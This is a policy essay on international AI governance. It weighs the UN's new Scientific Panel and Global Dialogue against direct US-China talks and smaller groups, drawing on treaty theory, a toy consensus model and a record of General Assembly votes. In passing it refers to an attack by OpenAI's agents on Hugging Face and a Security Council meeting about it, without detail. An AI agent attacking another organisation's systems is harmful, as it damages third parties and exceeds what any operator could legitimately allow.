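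The Scientific Panel's history supports the case against a UN role. Guterres's advisers proposed a panel to member states in March 2024, and it published its preliminary report 27 months later, in July 2026. The advisers had wanted a report every six months, with early warnings of new risks, but the General Assembly settled on one a year. Agreement on limits for AI models would probably take longer to negotiate, because the panel can only describe evidence.

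Once a body exists, it can move faster. In September 2026 the Panel published a detailed brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, about two months after it happened, and the Security Council met on the subject the same month. But neither the brief nor the meeting required any government to do anything. An hour's delay could matter in an attack by AI agents, so governments would need to have agreed on contacts and procedures beforehand.

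The UN's slowness matters less for broad norms, which go out of date more slowly than technical thresholds. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, would still make sense ten years later.

### Lack of money and enforcement

Members' dues pay for the UN's regular work, and the United States has the largest share, at 22%. In January 2026 Guterres wrote to member governments that unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. A budget rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit members for money it did not spend during a budget period, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it.

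By February there was talk of the UN running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres hoped members would pay their dues and change the rule. When a journalist asked why he thought the United States would pay, he replied, "Obligations are obligations," according to the UN transcript.

The Assembly called for the work to be done "within existing resources", so the UN's technology office, the ITU and UNESCO supply staff for the Panel's secretariat, which Gill coordinates. The 40 experts are unpaid, and AEI warned that this could make it hard to recruit scientists from poorer countries. Chatham House reported that the technology office would apparently rely on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies, and that some experts feared for its independence. Such funding could give companies the kind of influence that Washington fears China will have.

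The Panel and the Dialogue both went ahead in July 2026 despite the shortage. A two-day meeting and reports by unpaid experts are fairly cheap. Checking whether companies comply with limits would take inspectors, secure facilities and a lot of computing power, and governments would have to fund it for years. The money argument is weak against the UN's present AI bodies but strong against a future UN inspectorate. It is also partly circular when the United States makes it, because the United States owes the UN the most money.

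AEI argues that the UN cannot make states follow its resolutions, which would be "effectively impotent" if a major AI power refused to take part. This is correct, but moving the talks to a smaller forum would not solve the problem. No court or police force would make the United States or China keep a bilateral agreement either. Each would comply because it wanted the other to keep doing its part.

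Chatham House called the UN's new bodies "mostly powerless" but argued that norms can be powerful without being binding. Sceptics who agree that the bodies are mostly powerless cannot also claim that they threaten American sovereignty today.

### American scepticism before Trump

The Biden administration also resisted new UN bodies for AI. In April 2024, Lynch, a reporter for the development news site Devex, obtained a confidential paper that American officials had given to other governments. In it, the officials called proposals for any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. They also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions and rejected the idea that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI.

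A month earlier, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States drafted and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The officials did not think this contradicted their paper, which warned against reading the resolution as a call for new UN agencies. They suggested that existing agencies could do the work, with the Food and Agriculture Organization studying AI in food production and the World Meteorological Organization studying it in weather forecasting. Neither agency has any obvious competence to judge whether an advanced model is safe.

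An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner later accused the UN of trying to take over AI governance "at times with the help of the Biden Administration". The confidential paper suggests that this help had firm limits. Still, the Biden administration joined the consensus that September on the Global Digital Compact, which promised a panel and a dialogue. It also backed the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It objected to a central role for the UN, whereas Kratsios rejects global governance altogether. A future president might participate more fully in the UN's discussions, but this history gives little reason to expect American support for a UN regulator.

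### What Washington is building instead

The Trump administration wants to make American technology the world's standard by promoting exports of complete packages, from chips to applications, and expects American technical standards to spread with them. Chinese models limit how widely American technology can spread. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express.

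The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI among friendly countries. India joined in February 2026, and the group had 24 signatories by June. Pax Silica is meant to make members less dependent on suppliers that could use that dependence to pressure them, mainly China. China could hardly join without defeating that purpose, and the group sets no safety limits on AI models that China could accept as a non-member.

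Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has left room for some work on safety. In June 2026 he said the administration was talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Those talks do not include China either.

At home, the administration relies on voluntary commitments. Kratsios told the Council that the administration had worked with leading companies on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Six days later, Trump signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

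China could match these commitments more easily than any other part of the American approach. Chinese companies are unlikely to sign an accord with the White House, but Beijing could ask its own developers to create safety teams and hire auditors. The two governments could then compare their requirements in direct talks, without a treaty or a UN vote. But neither could check the other's audits without access to the evidence behind them.

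## The case for norms at the UN and technical terms in smaller groups

In the common view, the UN should set broad norms for AI and smaller groups should agree on technical terms. The United States and China would be following this division if they compared their companies' audits in direct talks. The record so far fits the view of the UN's role, since Natorski found that multilateral work on AI has produced soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. The claim that small groups can agree on more needs its own evidence.

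### Who holds this position

Few writers defend the whole position, and several who appear to support it make narrower claims.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to making this case. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's summary of Chinese views in May 2026, reports that Sun would extend that understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the UN. He would also add detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would need to agree on "red lines". The principle would therefore go to the UN while the two powers worked on the detail. But Sun's proposal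 starts from one military subject and does not rule out a detailed UN text on others.

His colleague Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, such as methods of safety evaluation, shared terminology and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes similar topics but insists that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club. But according to an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead other countries to an effective framework. Chinese scholars differ on how much the two powers should do between themselves, even though their government stresses the UN.

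Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also favours direct talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and good practice. Sheehan does not discuss the UN. He thinks that mutually binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present, and he treats them as a bonus.

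Klein and Patrick (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) expect several institutions with different memberships to govern AI, some universal and others small groups "among like-minded nations". The United States and China are not like-minded, so this arrangement might not put them in the same small group.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, the think tank analyst Ryan Nabil argues that the UN should offer inclusive dialogue and voluntary frameworks, mostly on non-military uses, while technologically advanced, like-minded countries run joint research. But he also wants the ITU, a UN agency, to do more on technical standards, which would put part of the technical work inside the UN, contrary to the common view that it doesn't belong there.

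### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

The theory behind the position starts from the depth of a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure depth by how much a treaty changes its members' behaviour compared with having no treaty. Other scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

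Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts music rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at the next concerts and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. A government that never intended to attack foreign hospitals will comply with a norm against it, so its compliance is very weak evidence of whether it would obey a demanding rule.

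Their model of enforcement has two states, each of which would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for a while if it cheats and the other complies. The threat that the other side will suspend the deal deters each from cheating. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, the threatened suspension must last two periods. Deeper cuts require longer threatened suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end the deal permanently can support a cut of only about 37%.

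The limit applies even between two states, so excluding other countries does not remove it. It could be even tighter for AI, because the threat of suspending an agreement works only if each government can detect cheating, which is difficult when the activity happens inside laboratories and data centres. Suspension also comes too late if the cheating has already given one side a lasting lead.

In 1998, the same three authors made a separate argument about membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water and vote on a single pollution limit for everyone. If all eleven vote, the majority settles on the limit preferred by the sixth-cleanest state. If only the five cleanest form a group, they settle on the third-cleanest state's preferred limit, which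 is much stricter. This argument is the basis for the common advice to start with a few committed states and admit others later.

### A toy model of consensus

Under consensus, the least willing state limits what can be agreed, so the number of states matters more than it does in a vote. A toy model gives an idea of the size of this effect, but its assumptions are invented and it does not predict any real negotiation.

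Suppose a text can have any level of detail from 0, a bare norm, to 10, a full technical agreement with definitions, thresholds and inspections, and that each state will accept detail up to some maximum. The maximums are random and independent, with every level between 0 and 10 equally likely. A consensus text can then be no more detailed than the lowest maximum among the participating states.

With n states, the expected result is 10/(n + 1), because the n maximums divide the scale into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lowest maximum is at the end of the first gap.

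| Negotiating group | Independent positions | Expected level of detail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two powers | 2 | 3.3 |
| Small group | 5 | 1.7 |
| UN members in ten blocs | 10 | 0.9 |
| UN members acting separately | 193 | 0.05 |

Two states reach a much more specific text than 193 do, though 3.3 out of 10 is still fairly vague. The row for ten blocs is more realistic than the last row, because groups such as the EU and the G77 often speak for their members at the UN. Negotiating in blocs raises the expected result about eighteenfold, but this generously assumes that a bloc does not simply adopt the position of its own most reluctant member.

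The General Assembly could vote instead. If all 193 states voted, the most detailed text that a majority of 97 would accept has an expected level of 5, which is middling but more detailed than the two powers would expect to reach by themselves. But the other 96 states could refuse to be bound by it, and the chance that the United States and China would both be among the 97 is only about one in four.

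In the model so far, the two powers are typical states. Suppose instead that China accepts detail up to level 1, the United States up to level 2, and every other country up to level 3 or more. Agreement then stops at level 1 both at the UN and in direct talks between the United States and China, so excluding the other 191 states gains nothing. A smaller group can agree on more detail than the UN only if some state outside the group accepts less detail than every state inside it.

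The two powers appear to be among the reluctant countries. Both declined to sign the September 2026 declaration in which 22 countries called for mandatory testing of advanced AI, and the United States and Russia helped keep binding language out of the latest decision on autonomous weapons.

Supporters of small groups can reply that the most a government will accept depends on who the other parties are. The United States might accept a duty to report incidents to China if it received Chinese reports in return, but refuse the same duty towards 192 governments, most of which have nothing comparable to report. I expect this is true of some terms, and it is a better argument for direct talks than the arithmetic. But it relies on reciprocity, so it applies only if each side wants to learn something from the other.

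### When states can accept different duties

The eleven-state example and the toy model assume that every member accepts the same terms. Gilligan shows that the trade-off between breadth and depth disappears in a model where states can accept different levels.

He gives the example of three states that share a body of water. Two of them want it clean, and the third does not much care. The third wants permission for its own pollution, so the other two can win it over without polluting more themselves. It can agree to a modest cut while they make large ones, and all three end up better off.

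In a numerical example with five states, four would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5 units. A treaty among all five lowers it to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its own emissions by only a third. Three of the other four cut more than they would under the four-state treaty, because the fifth state's participation makes the treaty worth more to them.

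The Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, did not hold every member to the same level of emissions. Gilligan notes that it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the gases.

A UN agreement on AI could work similarly. It could require countries whose companies train the most powerful models to have them tested before release, and ask other countries only to report incidents. A country with no such companies would have little reason to block the testing rules. The UN's large membership is therefore a weaker objection to a technical agreement there than the toy model implies.

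Giving countries different duties does less to help the United States and China agree with each other. Neither is likely to accept a stricter limit on its own AI development than the other accepts, so they would still need roughly equal terms. Some provisions also have to be identical for everyone. For example, if two governments define an incident differently, they will misread each other's reports.

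Gilligan's result also depends on a rule that no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted it. Without that rule, the fifth state in the example would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. Real treaties usually take effect before every invited state has accepted them. The model also assumes that states know one another's preferences and can see cheating, and neither is safe to assume for AI. A government that expects lighter duties if it seems reluctant will exaggerate its reluctance, and a uniform rule removes that incentive.

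The few statistical comparisons of treaties have found little sign of a trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation when states first form an agreement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that one appears later, as a consensus-based body admits more members and finds it harder to deepen their cooperation. That would be a serious problem for AI rules, whose thresholds need frequent revision. States might sign a UN treaty with different levels of duty and then fail to agree on any updates.

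### Matching the forum to the problem

Rational-choice theories of institutional design hold that states choose an institution's membership to suit the problem they are trying to solve. The theories predict a small group when members have strong reasons to cheat, because compliance gets harder to enforce as numbers grow, and a large group when states only need a common standard. For example, no country gains by departing from a common format for incident reports, and the format becomes more useful as more countries adopt it.

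Including more states also helps when they disagree over who gets what. When two rivals negotiate alone, each may see any gain for the other as its own loss. Adding other states reduces that concern and makes more trades possible. This is a reason not to leave AI safety entirely to the United States and China, whose governments both see the technology as a contest. Uncertainty about the facts is another reason for a central body, such as the UN's Scientific Panel, where states can pool their information.

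On this theory, some technical terms belong in a large forum. The incentive to cheat is probably a better guide to where a commitment belongs than its level of detail, which is the common test. A long and highly technical standard for labelling AI-generated images might suit the ITU, while a one-line promise to stop training models above a certain size would need close verification between the countries able to train them.

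### The UN as one forum among several

Governments have already spread work on climate change across several forums. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) call this arrangement a "regime complex", meaning a loosely linked set of agreements on the same subject with no overall authority. It included the UN's climate convention, the G20, groups of large emitters, World Bank funds and many bilateral deals.

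They explain the pattern in three ways. Climate change consists of many different problems, from forests to power stations, which no single institution can easily handle. Countries that share an interest form groups and keep the benefits for members. Governments also act at different times, and those that move first build institutions they are later reluctant to change. All three explanations apply to AI. For example, a cyberattack on a hospital, a biological weapon and a shortage of computing power have little in common as diplomatic problems.

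Keohane and Victor argue that such an arrangement can adapt to different issues and change over time more easily than one comprehensive treaty. Their example of a universal forum is the climate convention, which for years had no formal voting procedure because adopting one required unanimous consent and oil-exporting states refused to give it. Progress sometimes came from elsewhere. The G20 agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and some studies found that the ozone treaty had done more to limit warming gases than the UN's Kyoto Protocol.

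Their evidence for small groups is mixed, however. Under George W. Bush, the United States set up a six-country partnership on clean technology that included China and India. Despite its small size, the partnership never fulfilled its potential, partly because some officials in Washington opposed any effort to limit warming and the other members doubted what it offered them.

Overlapping forums also bring dangers of their own. Their rules can conflict, each can become another place to block progress, and governments can shop for the forum with the weakest standards. Keohane and Victor judge such arrangements by six criteria:

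- coherence, or whether the parts support one another
- accountability to governments and the public
- effectiveness, which takes both compliance and suitable rules
- determinacy, or how clear the rules are
- sustainability under political pressure
- epistemic quality, which includes consistency with scientific knowledge and the ability to revise rules

A private arrangement between Washington and Beijing would be weak on accountability, because other countries would live with the consequences but could not question the terms. International rules on AI would also be less coherent if the two powers and the UN defined an AI incident differently.

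Keohane and Victor concede that a legitimate, adaptable and effective comprehensive system would probably be better, if governments could agree on one. Keohane repeated this in a November 2010 lecture, also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, and recommended making "the best of a bad situation". He would have kept the UN's climate convention as an umbrella for the other efforts but made it less central. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the same research and finds that many of the trade-offs for AI depend on how well a central body is designed. Comparing a well-run small group with a badly designed UN agency, or the reverse, does little to show which kind of forum is better.

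An anonymous participant in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised proposed something like Keohane's umbrella for AI. The participant thought the UN's most plausible role was as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating the work of many separate bodies through its existing relationships with them rather than creating new frameworks. Tanner and colleagues report this suggestion without endorsing it.

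The UN's work as a conductor would probably be modest. Its staff could track who is working on what, compare definitions and point out gaps. New York and California, for example, have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and participants in the discussion warned that different reporting methods could make results impossible to compare across jurisdictions. Countries face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

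But the UN could not force states to coordinate. The United States and China would decide how much to disclose about their own talks, and members of WAICO or Pax Silica could ignore advice to align their standards. This kind of coordination works best where states already want compatibility, such as in terminology, and would have little effect on a dispute over inspections.

Tony Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, thinks the UN could do more than coordinate. Its existing bodies, he argues in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, might eventually lead to a negotiated text or a treaty. He warns that without a credible central mechanism, states will compete to spread incompatible rules. He adds that the AI summits held outside the UN since 2023 have struggled to turn their declarations into coordinated, lasting results. Those summits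 had far fewer members than the UN, which is some evidence that a smaller membership alone does not produce detailed agreements.

### Secrecy, expertise, linkage and speed

Another argument for small groups is that they can better keep sensitive technical details secret. Sheehan notes that learning how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to learning how to build it. A test of whether a model can help design a new pathogen, for example, has to specify what a dangerous answer would contain. Two governments can restrict those details to a few officials, but a draft circulated to 193 delegations would soon leak.

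The need for secrecy is a strong reason to keep some material out of the UN, but it is not in itself a reason for talks between rivals. The United States would worry more about China learning its methods than about most other countries learning them. Secrecy favours groups of close allies, who can share more but have less need to check on each other.

Sheehan suggests that the two powers share techniques that add far more safety than capability. His example is a method that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which the United States should want even an adversary to adopt. If such exchanges seem too risky, he suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing instead. That fallback may be useful, but it is much closer to a shared principle than to a technical agreement.

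His better argument for small meetings is that officials who talk at length can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even though they cannot simply trust what the other side promises. Delegates reading prepared statements to a hall of 193 countries learn much less about each other.

Another reason to negotiate technical terms in smaller groups is expertise. Nabil observes that a handful of countries and their companies have most of the world's advanced knowledge of AI, and many foreign ministries could not judge whether a proposed test works. A small group of advanced countries can send specialists who understand one another. But companies hold much of this knowledge, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stressed when it announced a discussion of the UN's role, and talks between governments can leave companies out as easily as a UN meeting can. The ITU, a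 UN agency, has companies among its members. The need for expertise is a reason to choose negotiators carefully, but they could still negotiate inside the UN.

Sheehan also warns against assuming that only the United States has something to teach. China has four years of experience with detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. A forum limited to America's allies would miss that experience.

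The third argument is that a small group can keep a narrower agenda than the UN, where governments can tie agreement on one subject to concessions on another, a practice called linkage. They can withhold support for safety measures until they get help with technology or funding, and they can bring in disputes unrelated to AI.

However, the United States and China have many disputes that they could bring to their own talks. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed planned talks on AI protocols, trade and investment as the meeting's three most important achievements. Sheehan insists that the AI dialogue must not become a way for China to trade safety measures for looser American controls on chips. He thinks that a half-hearted concession would produce poor safety work, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only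 want to bargain. Cai says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone, and that safety should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI or scientific exchange. These positions leave room for talks about accidents and testing, but it will be hard to keep chip controls out of the discussion.

Linking an agreement to other issues can also help. A country that gains little from the agreement may accept it in exchange for something else, and the risk of losing several benefits at once discourages cheating. Developing countries might accept incident reporting at the UN if it came with training and equipment. If two powers rule out all such links, each has to want the agreement for its own terms, which leaves considerably fewer possible agreements.

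The last reason to settle technical terms in smaller groups is speed. UN members' first scheduled chance to start negotiating an AI treaty is their review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028, and the negotiation would come after that. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue and had agreed on an incident channel by September.

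China and the United States had also gone the previous two years without any formal talks on AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It is therefore unclear which route would be faster over a decade.

Scientific reports offer a possible compromise. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, a British-led report on advanced AI, launched with 28 countries and the EU, accomplished a great deal in a short time. The report had a narrow scope, a limited set of participants and a short mandate, while the UN was preparing its own report process. A small group could produce an early version of an assessment for a universal body to take up later. This is easier with evidence than with inspections, because a government can read a report without giving foreigners access to anything.

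### Evidence that would refute the position

The claim that UN forums cannot write detailed security terms would be wrong if one of them adopted measurable limits on advanced AI, with a way to check compliance, and both the United States and China accepted them. A technical standard from the ITU would not be enough, since countries have little reason to cheat on it, nor would a General Assembly vote if either power stayed out.

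There would be reason to doubt that small groups do better if the United States and China met regularly for several years and still produced only general statements. A single failed meeting would prove little, because definitions and thresholds take time to negotiate. Supporters should therefore say in advance what they expect from the two-power talks and by when. A reasonable early test is whether the incident channel gets a written definition of an incident, a reporting deadline and a list of the information to be shared.

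When a detailed proposal fails at the UN, a smaller group could avoid the objections of states with no large AI developers, but the United States and China would raise their objections in any other venue too. Recorded votes and published drafts show who objected more reliably than consensus talks, where a reluctant power can let another state block the proposal.

The two powers might also reach a private agreement only after UN talks had produced the definitions it uses or put pressure on both of them to act. Small groups would then have written the final terms, but they might not have been able to do so without the UN talks.

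## Have the United States and China accepted the same UN texts on AI?

The UN General Assembly has made five main decisions on civilian AI since March 2024. The United States and China both accepted the first three and took opposite sides on the last two. The Assembly publishes its decisions, so the claim that the UN is good at setting norms is easier to check than the claim that small groups are good at technical terms.

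| Date | Text | Led by | Result | United States | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | No vote | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building | China | No vote | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | No vote | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
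| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Against | For | For |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft on support for the Panel and Dialogue | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining | Against | For | Against |

The November result is provisional. It comes from the Second Committee, where all 193 members sit, and the full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

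Accounts also differ on how many states abstained in the committee vote. Russian media report 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The total would then be 183 states, which is probably right because two other drafts in the same batch drew 183 and 184 votes. But 47 could be a copying error, since EconoTimes gives the same number of abstentions for a trade draft. The AI draft passed either way, because abstentions do not count towards the majority.

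### The American and Chinese texts of 2024

American diplomats consulted more than 120 countries on the first resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The 11 March draft had 55 sponsors, including 19 of the EU's 27 members but not China. By the time the resolution passed, China was among its 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's own text followed in July with more than 140 sponsors and American support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary.

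The United States led work on the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and China led work on the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Their main clauses compare as follows.

| Subject | American-led text | Chinese-led text |
|---|---|---|
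| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Gaps between countries | "Resolves to bridge" them | The same words |
| Risks | Lists discrimination, damage to reliable information, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious use, among others | Mentions "potential risks and challenges" |
| Testing before release | Encourages it | No request |
| Incidents | Encourages ways for users and outsiders to report them | No request |
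| Human rights | Asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
| Sharing technology | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Open-source AI | Encourages research on its role in development | Asks states to consider its benefits and risks |
| Practical help | Funding, infrastructure, training and technical assistance | The same, plus joint laboratories and AI centres |
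| The UN's role | "Uniquely contributes" to global consensus on AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Deadlines | None | One report by the Secretary-General |

Some of the overlap is word for word. Both texts divide the life of an AI system into the same 11 stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and both call for systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive. The American list also includes "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible", which the Chinese list omits. China's drafters may have just been shortening the list rather than deliberately dropping privacy, since China had no reason to object to sustainable development, the subject of much of its own text.

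The texts differ most on safety. The American text has a paragraph with 17 sub-paragraphs, and several describe work a safety institute might do, such as classifying risks, testing systems before release and collecting incident reports. China co-sponsored the American text but repeated very little of this paragraph in its own resolution. The Chinese text instead adds points that matter to the G77: fighting poverty, equal opportunities in developing AI, and cooperation among developing countries.

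The two countries sometimes used the same words for different aims. The American resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and so does the Chinese one, adopted three months later. On the day the Chinese resolution passed, Fu used the phrase to criticize a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Chinese text also expresses concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI. China probably had American sanctions in mind, but Washington could accept the sentence because it considers its sanctions lawful.

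Fu said that China also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. But his resolution gives the UN a central role only in "international development cooperation", which covers aid and training, and elsewhere says only that the UN has an important role in building AI capacity. The Biden administration was telling other governments that spring that it did not want the UN at the centre of AI work, so China may have accepted the narrower phrase to keep American support.

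Both texts are very general. Only one of their 28 numbered paragraphs sets a task with a deadline, which was for the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session on the difficulties that developing countries face. Most of the others encourage states or call on them to act. The American text's paragraph on testing and incidents applies only "where appropriate" and in line with each country's "national priorities and circumstances", so a government that tested nothing could still say it was complying. The nearest thing to a rule is the request to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", but each government decides for itself which systems those are.

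The general wording helped both powers accept the text. In 2024 they endorsed its encouragement to test AI systems before release, but in September 2026 neither signed the declaration in which 22 countries asked for such tests to be mandatory. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, acceptance of a text this mild is little evidence of whether either government would accept a demanding one.

The 2024 texts did give governments a lasting common vocabulary. In August 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution from Tajikistan that made 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*. The name comes from the American text, although a commemorative day creates almost no obligations.

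### The United States asks for a vote

Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, passed without a vote seven months into Trump's second term. The United States could easily have forced one. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU's speaker said the AI consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities.

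The American silence proved to be weak evidence of support. At the Security Council a month later, Kratsios rejected centralized control of AI, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. Its delegate registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Less than two years earlier, the United States had drafted a resolution acknowledging that the UN system, consistent with its mandate, contributed "uniquely" to global consensus on AI.

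Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, Newsday reported. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. But the 117 votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, and 72 members did not vote at all.

The same afternoon, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's inspection unit without a vote. The United States was still taking part in the organisation's routine business while objecting to its work on AI.

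The United States was also calling votes on many other subjects. The Second Committee handles a yearly text on information and communications technologies for development. It approved the 2024 version without a vote after American and EU amendments failed, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. A year later the text passed by 174 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). In November 2026, EconoTimes reported, 12 of the 13 texts in the committee's batch went to a vote. The United States opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran.

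Consensus on AI was therefore lost partly because the United States has changed how it behaves at the UN generally, which makes the loss weaker evidence of a new American view on AI norms. But American officials have also given reasons specific to AI, and the change extends to military uses. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

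### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 3,000 participants. They included delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, research and civil society, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions.

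Attendance was high partly because many delegates had another reason to be in Geneva. The Assembly had scheduled the Dialogue alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*). Even so, the 163 delegations far outnumbered the members of any of the seven initiatives that the UN's Advisory Body examined in 2024, and the Dialogue improved access for the many countries outside those initiatives.

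The United States sent working-level officials, after missing the launch in September 2025. Attending did not commit either the United States or China to anything. The summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, covers the gaps in AI between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. It also records calls for developing countries to gain access to AI and the means to develop and govern it.

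These themes suit the participating governments, whose written submissions, unlike those of most other groups, had put capacity-building ahead of safety. This is unsurprising, because most countries have no company that trains advanced models and would gain more from computing power and skilled staff than from a rule on testing. China took the same position in February, when it urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

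But these priorities make it less likely that norms agreed at the UN will lead to safety terms between the major powers. A forum where each government has an equal say tends to spend its time on what most governments want, and most do not regard the dangers of advanced models as their most pressing concern. Safety is on the Dialogue's agenda, but the Dialogue is more likely to produce agreement on training and equipment, where American and Chinese cooperation matters less.

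The co-chairs' summary identifies "emerging areas of convergence". Nobody negotiated its wording, so it cannot show whether the United States and China would have accepted it. Delegations that disagreed with a sentence had no need to object publicly, because the summary was not binding. The lack of negotiation became important in November, when Russia tried to put parts of the summary into a resolution.

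### The Panel's findings and its independence

The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report a few days before the Dialogue. Its best-known finding is that AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and, to a much smaller extent, China. The Panel's mandate prevents it from recommending how governments should respond. A developing country can cite the imbalance as a reason to share computing power, and the Trump administration can cite it as proof of a lead worth protecting.

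The Panel cannot regulate or recommend anything, which probably helped it win its 117 votes. A body that recommended limits on training would have given more governments a reason to object to its members. The United States still called the Panel an overreach.

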